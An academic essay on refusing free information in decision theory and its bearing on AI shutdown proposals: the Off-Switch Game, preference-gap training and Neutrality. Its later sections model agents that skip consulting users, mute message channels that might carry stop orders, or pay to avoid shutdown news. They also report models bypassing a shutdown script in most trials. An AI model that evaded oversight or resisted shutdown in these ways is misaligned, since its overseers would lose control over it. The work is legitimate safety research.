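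The first toss was irrelevant to Ann's choice, but she may also have to refuse relevant evidence. Suppose the coin has an unknown bias, so that after one head she should give a second head a probability of ⅔, and likewise for tails. On either side she can make a small bet, which wins or loses $1, or a large one, which wins $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she will make the small bet on the side she saw, which is worth ⅓. If she becomes overconfident, she may make the large bet, which is really worth −2. (Neth sets her confidence at 90%, where the two bets tie, so suppose it is 95%.) With a probability ε of overconfidence, looking is worth

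⅓ × (1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative if ε is above 1/7. Neth also proves that any doubt about conditionalising, however small, makes refusal obligatory in some decision, provided that the agent's errors don't tend to favour the better act. A patient might reasonably skip a blood test for this reason, if she expects to read too much into a small rise within the normal range.

Neth concludes that critics of other decision theories can't simply cite aversion to information, because expected utility theory sometimes requires it too. But Ann refuses information because she fears making a mistake, while the committee may pay to avoid it even though it expects to update correctly and follow its rule. A critic could therefore count aversion to information as irrational only in agents that are certain they will update and choose as their own theory requires.

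Even this restricted standard has exceptions. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, describes an agent that is certain to conditionalise but whose possible observations are not mutually exclusive. You are about to look at and smell a wall. You are 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. You give a 0.5% chance each to its being white sandalwood under a red light and its being red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume. On Das's account, you learn the wall's colour only if it is as it looks, and its material only if it is as it smells. Your confidence that it is red sandalwood therefore rises in all three cases. If it is red sandalwood, you become certain. If it is white sandalwood, you learn only that it is sandalwood, and your confidence rises to 0.99 ÷ 0.995, or about 99.5%. If it is perfumed wood, you learn only that it is red, and your confidence rises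 by the same amount.

Suppose you can have 0.9925 for certain or a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood. The bet is now worth 0.99, so you would take the certain amount. You can foresee that you will take the bet if you examine the wall first, so you should pay up to 0.0025 to choose before examining it. Das points out that this case doesn't depend on your having evidence without being sure that you have it, unlike the philosopher Timothy Williamson's unmarked clock, which Ahmed and Salow discuss. It does assume that perception can give you evidence about the wall itself, and not just about how it looks and smells, which a defender of Good's principle could deny.

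London and Mohseni credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing that Good's theorem also fails for merely finitely additive probabilities. Probabilities are countably additive if the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is always the sum of their separate probabilities. Merely finitely additive probabilities are guaranteed to add up this way only for finitely many events. They allow a fair lottery over all positive whole numbers, in which each number has probability zero although one is certain to win.

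Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a number. After heads, the number is 1 with probability ½, 2 with probability ¼, 3 with probability ⅛, and so on. After tails, it comes from the fair infinite lottery. Any particular number has positive probability given heads and zero probability given tails, so whichever number you learn, conditionalising makes you certain of heads. Now suppose you can take a bet that gains 1 on heads and loses 2 on tails. Before you learn the number, the bet's expected value is −0.5, so you would decline it. But you will take it once you learn the number, so you should pay any price below 0.5 not to learn it. Good's proof fails here because it splits a probability into a sum over the possible observations, and the probabilities of all the numbers add up to only ½.

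Kadane and colleagues exclude this case by requiring countable additivity, as their standard demands. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, who founded the modern theory of subjective probability, did not require it. Anyone who rejects imprecise beliefs because they can lead to aversion to evidence should be ready to reject beliefs that violate countable additivity too.

These cases show that refusing free evidence isn't always irrational, but they don't fully excuse the committee. Its problem involves only twenty marbles and two mutually exclusive observations, and it has no doubts about its updating. An agent with precise beliefs would have no reason to refuse the evidence in this problem. An agent with the committee's credal set needn't refuse it either, if it keeps to the bet it would have made without looking. The aversion comes from combining the credal set with a particular way of choosing,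 so it doesn't prove that the credal set is irrational.

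## What follows for AI agents that defer or have preference gaps

Developers can influence both what an AI agent believes and how it chooses, so they have some control over whether it will avoid free information. This matters for two proposals meant to keep AI agents under human control. The Off-Switch Game relies on an agent wanting to learn what people prefer. A later proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley is to train agents to have preference gaps.

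### Why an uncertain agent defers

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the Off-Switch Game in 2017. In the game, an AI agent tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what she wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either approve it or reject it by switching the agent off.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob is an AI assistant that could book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value in that range equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and in those cases the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and gets 0. So deferring is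 worth

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives if Alice approves exactly the actions that don't harm her. Deferring is then strictly better if Rob thinks the action could either help or harm her. They compared this result to Good's theorem.

### Does imprecision remove the reason to defer?

Neth argues that AI agents may not meet the assumptions behind this guarantee, which include having precise beliefs. Designers might prefer an agent with imprecise beliefs when there is too little evidence to fix a probability. But such agents sometimes avoid free information, so Rob might have no incentive to learn what Alice wants.

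This conclusion is premature, because Alice's answer in the Off-Switch Game is an unusually good kind of information. Let u be what the booking is worth to her. If Rob books at once, she gets u, and if he doesn't book, she gets 0. If he defers to her, she gets u when it is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is never less than she would get from either alternative. Deferring is therefore at least as good as both under every probability function.

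For example, Rob's credal set could contain two probability functions. The value of the booking is uniformly distributed from −40 to 60 under the first and from −60 to 40 under the second.

| | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 10 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to Alice | 18 | 8 |

Deferring is best under both functions, so maximality, E-admissibility and Gamma-maximin all require it. It makes no difference whether Alice's answer takes effect automatically or Rob hears it and then decides. Under both functions, booking has positive expected value after a "yes" and negative expected value after a "no", so Rob never has to choose between options it can't rank. Imprecision alone therefore doesn't remove Rob's reason to defer.

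Aversion to information causes trouble only if Alice tells Rob something that bears on the decision without settling it, and Rob must then decide alone. Suppose the hotel suits Alice either on work trips or on leisure trips, but not both, and Rob has no idea which. The booking is worth 30 if the hotel suits her trip and −10 if it doesn't. Her next trip is equally likely to be for work or leisure, so booking at once has an expected value of 10 under every function.

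| What Rob does | Value under every function |
|---|---|
| Lets Alice decide | 15 |
| Books without asking anything | 10 |
| Asks which kind of trip it is, then books half the time | 5 |
| Asks which kind of trip it is, then never books | 0 |

This problem has the same structure as the committee's problem with the urns, so Rob has the same reasons to avoid the news. Under Gamma-maximin, it would pay any price below 10 not to be told. Under maximality, it would pay any price below 5 if it knows that it will book half the time after either answer. Rob would still gladly let Alice make the decision, so the danger is that it will avoid asking her questions rather than that it will avoid her off switch.

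### When the answer might be wrong

Neth's other objection is that Alice's answer may not reflect her preferences. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Suppose Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40. If Alice's answers are always right, deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, deferring is worth

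0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

This is less than 40 when ε is above about 1.2%, so Rob should then book without asking. Rob doesn't need imprecise beliefs to conclude this. It isn't avoiding information either, since, as Neth points out, it would still be willing to hear Alice's answer if it could then ignore her. Deferring is worse because it commits Rob to doing what she says.

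Imprecise beliefs about Alice's reliability make Rob avoid her answer. Suppose Rob knows only that her error rate is between 0 and 5%, and can decide whether to book after hearing her. If she says "no", booking is worth −5 at an error rate of 0 and about 11 at an error rate of 5%. Gamma-maximin judges each option by its worst case, so Rob will obey her. Listening could then be worth as little as 40.5 − 41 × 0.05 = 38.45, while booking at once is worth 40. Rob will therefore book without asking, and would give up as much as 1.55 in value to avoid hearing her. With any single error rate for Alice in that range, Rob would be willing to listen for free.

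So Neth is right that imprecision can remove the incentive to consult people, but only if Rob can't fully trust the answer. Neth thinks misleading answers are common, and that even one failure to defer could be catastrophic if the action is irreversible. Neth adds that AI agents have particular reason to doubt their own updating, because exact conditionalising is computationally intractable in general.

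### When the person has preference gaps

Alice may also have no fixed answer to give. Developers often train language models by showing people two responses and asking which is better, without letting them say they can't rank the two. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between options she can't compare will look irrational to the AI. She may choose at random, and then reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. If Rob takes these reversals for errors, it has a reason to discount what she tells it. In the last example, an error rate of only 1.2% was enough to give it that reason.

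Benavoli and colleagues therefore drop the assumption that preferences are complete. This gives Rob a more accurate picture of Alice, but it also means that he can again do better by avoiding free information. Suppose, as in Hare's two-box case, that Alice has a preference gap between a seaside hotel and a mountain hotel. A booking site offers both without naming them, and one has a small discount. If Rob first finds out which hotel is which and asks Alice to choose, she will pick at random and may miss the discount. By Alice's own preferences, Rob does better to book the discounted offer before either of them learns which hotel it is for.

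The theorem about deferring doesn't cover this case because it assumes that Alice has a correct choice to make. But Rob still has no reason to evade her control. If it asked her while the hotels were unnamed, she would tell it to take the discount, so she would have a say and avoid the loss.

Benavoli and colleagues also propose giving a shutdown instruction lexical priority, so that no gain on the task can outweigh obeying it. This determines what the AI should do once it receives an instruction, but designers would still need to consider whether the AI has a reason to seek or avoid messages that might contain one.

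### When each side knows something different

Even when an AI agent and its user both have precise beliefs and complete preferences, the agent may do better by not deferring. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an AI has written code to delete some of a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

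| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

An AI that wants exactly what the user wants will sometimes run code without asking her. Not running the code is worth 0. If the AI always asks first, the user can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. She should then refuse on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2, for an overall average of 1. The pair does better if the AI runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth 1 on average, and asking about modern code is worth 2.5, since the user refuses on version 1.0 and gains 5 on version 2.0. The overall average is then 1.75.

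If the AI could tell her which code it had written, she could choose correctly in all four cases. Her choices would then be worth (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2 on average, and the AI could safely leave every decision to her. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that either side can make all the decisions if the other can share everything it has observed.

They also prove a counterpart of Good's theorem: giving either side better information never lowers the best result the pair can achieve. But it can make the AI defer less often. In some games, the AI defers less when the user knows more, because the best way to combine their information changes. Information can therefore benefit the user while weakening the AI's incentive to wait for her, even when neither side would pay to avoid it.

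### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposal doesn't require the AI to share anyone's goals. Its purpose is to stop even an agent with bad goals from resisting shutdown. A trajectory is everything that an agent does and encounters until it shuts down, and its length is the time until then. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, describe how to train an agent to meet two conditions:

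1. It has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

For example, the agent might prefer three coins to two when shutdown is early, but have no preference between two coins with an early shutdown and three with a late one. This is a preference gap, since adding a coin to either option doesn't create a preference. By Thornley and colleagues' definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and has no preference if it would choose between the two at random.

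In practice, an agent is rarely certain when it will shut down, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Given some further assumptions, the two conditions imply a principle called Neutrality, which applies when two lotteries give positive probability to the same trajectory lengths. If one lottery is at least as good as the other at every length, and better at some length, the agent must choose it. The main assumption is that an agent won't give something up to change the chances of outcomes it doesn't rank. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that did so to someone who freely decides to settle a choice by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin.

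*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland et al., 2026) extends the training to more capable agents. One of its test questions shows what Neutrality requires. A language model drafting a speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown and a 40% chance of a late one. The draft will score 4 if shutdown is early and 9 if it is late. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the scores will then be 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximised its expected score would do it. Neutrality forbids it because the draft would be worse whether shutdown came early or late.

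### A case where news removes a preference

Such an agent could still have a reason to avoid news. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin, and the agent must choose between X and Y without seeing the result.

| | Coin landed heads | Coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | Early shutdown, score 5 | Late shutdown, score 9 |
| Option Y | Late shutdown, score 8 | Early shutdown, score 4 |

Under each option, early and late shutdown are equally likely. X scores 5 instead of 4 if shutdown comes early, and 9 instead of 8 if late, so Neutrality requires the agent to choose X.

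Now suppose the agent sees how the coin landed before choosing. If it landed heads, X leads to an early shutdown and Y to a late one, so the agent has no preference between them. If it landed tails, the shutdown times are reversed and the agent again has no preference, so it will pick at random after either result. Half of its early shutdowns will come from X after heads and half from Y after tails, for an average score of 4.5. Its late shutdowns will average 8.5.

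| | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look, takes X | 5 | 9 |
| Pays 0.4 not to look, takes X | 4.6 | 8.6 |
| Looks, then picks | 4.5 | 8.5 |

If scores measure the agent's utility at each length, paying 0.4 is better at both lengths than looking. An agent that predicts its own picks and applies Neutrality must therefore pay. The result holds if the agent chooses the late option with any probability strictly between 0 and 1, provided the probability is the same after heads and tails, because the averages are still 4.5 and 8.5.

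The training makes this kind of picking likely. It puts the agent through repeated runs of the same task and lowers the reward for lengths it has already chosen often. In the i-th run, the agent's reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Take λ = 0.9 and two lengths, and suppose the agent chose the long one in its first three runs. In the fourth run, choosing it again multiplies the reward by about 0.85, while choosing the short one multiplies it by about 1.17. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate deliberately, and its best policy is to choose a length at random.

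In the 2025 experiments, simple agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay shutdown. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed it nearly every time, while agents trained with the new reward pressed it about half the time. The latter scored 0.9945 on a randomness scale where 1 means equal chances. In the newer tests in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the language model Qwen3-8B's average probability of choosing the longer option fell from 0.995 to 0.487 after this training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.789 to 0.502.

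An agent could avoid the loss by deciding on X before it looks and keeping to that plan. But the training discourages this. If the repeated runs all show heads, an agent that always takes X will shut down early every time, and its reward will fall.

### Is the agent ever certain enough?

A weakness of the example is that it assumes the coin settles exactly when the agent will shut down. Thornley argues that competent agents will never be this certain. An agent that gives some trajectory length a probability of zero can't raise that probability by conditionalising, whatever it later observes, so agents should give every length a nonzero probability.

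Suppose that after heads, X still has a 1% chance of a late shutdown and Y a 1% chance of an early one, with the reverse after tails. If X still scores 5 or 9 and Y still scores 4 or 8, then X is better at both lengths after either result. Neutrality now requires the agent to take X even after seeing the coin, so the agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid looking. Any doubt about the length is enough to remove the aversion in the original example.

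This rescue works because Neutrality ignores how probable each length is. But ignoring those probabilities creates another problem. Neutrality gives no verdict when one option is better at the early length and the other at the late one, so the full proposal uses a stronger principle, Neutrality+. Cullen and colleagues state it for two lotteries, X and Y, that give positive probability to the same finite set of lengths. The agent must choose X if

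Σ over lengths l of u(X | l) > Σ over lengths l of u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that shutdown comes at length l. This is like expected utility without the probabilities of the different lengths. The agent behaves as though nothing it does could affect when it shuts down.

This principle leaves no preference gap between such lotteries unless the two sums are equal. But it can require an agent to pay to avoid free information, even when every length has a positive probability. Suppose the agent can write a quick report, which scores 10 whether shutdown is early or late, or a long one, which scores 21 if shutdown is late and 0 if it is early. Maintenance is equally likely to be on or off today. Shutdown has a 90% chance of being early if maintenance is on, and a 90% chance of being late if it is off. The agent can also leave the choice to a scheduling program,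 which orders the quick report when maintenance is on and the long one when it is off.

| Plan | Expected score if shutdown is early | Expected score if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write the quick report | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Always write the long report | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Use the scheduling program | 9 | 19.9 | 28.9 |

Without further information, the agent uses the scheduling program. If it learns that maintenance is on, it writes the long report, with a sum of 21, rather than the quick report, with a sum of 20, although shutdown will probably come before it can finish. If it learns that maintenance is off, the sums are still 20 and 21, so it again writes the long report. It therefore expects a sum of 21 if it learns whether maintenance is on and 28.9 if it doesn't. It must accept any deduction below 3.95 from its score to avoid finding out, since the deduction applies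 at both lengths and so counts twice in the sum.

Before the news, the agent takes into account that early shutdowns mostly happen on maintenance days. After the news, it drops the probabilities of the two lengths, and so ignores what it has just learned about shutdown. This happens without any random picking. Designers can give one length more weight than another, but they must fix the weights in advance, so the agent still can't adjust them when it hears about the maintenance. Keeping to the original plan would also be harder than in the case of X and Y, because the agent would have to act against a preference.

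### Avoiding a message or resisting shutdown

An agent that avoids news isn't necessarily trying to stay switched on. In the example with X and Y, an agent that picks each option with equal probability has a 50% chance of an early shutdown whether or not it looks at the coin. It gives something up to avoid looking because it then gets a better score for each length of time it might stay on. In the maintenance example too, the news doesn't change whether maintenance takes place.

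In many cases, the agent will be harmlessly indifferent to the news, as it was when each option kept a 1% chance of the other length. When it does pay to avoid the news, it will pay no more than it expects to lose by listening. The greater harm may come when it can't avoid the message and then ignores it. If the agent learns that maintenance is on, its long report has an expected score of only 2.1, while the quick one would have scored 10. Someone who relies on the agent would want it to respond to a shutdown warning by finishing its most urgent work.

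Avoiding messages becomes a safety problem if the same channel also carries shutdown commands. An agent that muted the channel to avoid maintenance notices might miss an order to stop. Thornley's argument that agents won't resist shutdown assumes that, for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good at every length and better at some length. Muting the channel can violate this assumption because it gives the agent a benefit unrelated to staying on. In the maintenance example, muting it for a fee of 0.4 gives a score of 8.6 if shutdown is early, while listening gives 0. Designers could reduce this risk by sending shutdown commands through a separate mechanism that works whether or not the agent reads its messages.

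Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends partly on how likely AI agents are to resist shutdown without such training. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that proposed solutions impose a high "safety tax" by making models perform worse, and that the evidence of dangerous resistance is still limited. In one experiment Thorstad discusses, three models from 2025 bypassed a shutdown script between 88% and 95% of the time when told only to complete a task. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thornley and colleagues call the tax small in their own experiments, but they measured how much extra training the agents needed to collect coins well, not what an agent loses by ignoring or avoiding news about shutdown.

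None of these training experiments let an agent pay to avoid information. The closest evidence comes from questions like the one about the speech, where a model can pay to change its chances of shutdown. After training, Qwen's average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. Both models moved towards Neutrality without fully satisfying it. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at both lengths, even though Neutrality requires it to influence shutdown in those cases. A model may therefore fail to avoid news in the cases where the theory implies it should.

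Researchers could test this with questions in the same format that offer a model options X and Y and let it give up a fraction of a point to keep the coin hidden. In one version, the coin would determine when shutdown happens, and in another it would only make one shutdown time more likely. Under Neutrality, a model that foresees its own random picks will give up the fraction of a point in the first version but not in the second. The maintenance example would test whether a model trained to satisfy Neutrality+ avoids information even when it isn't picking at random.
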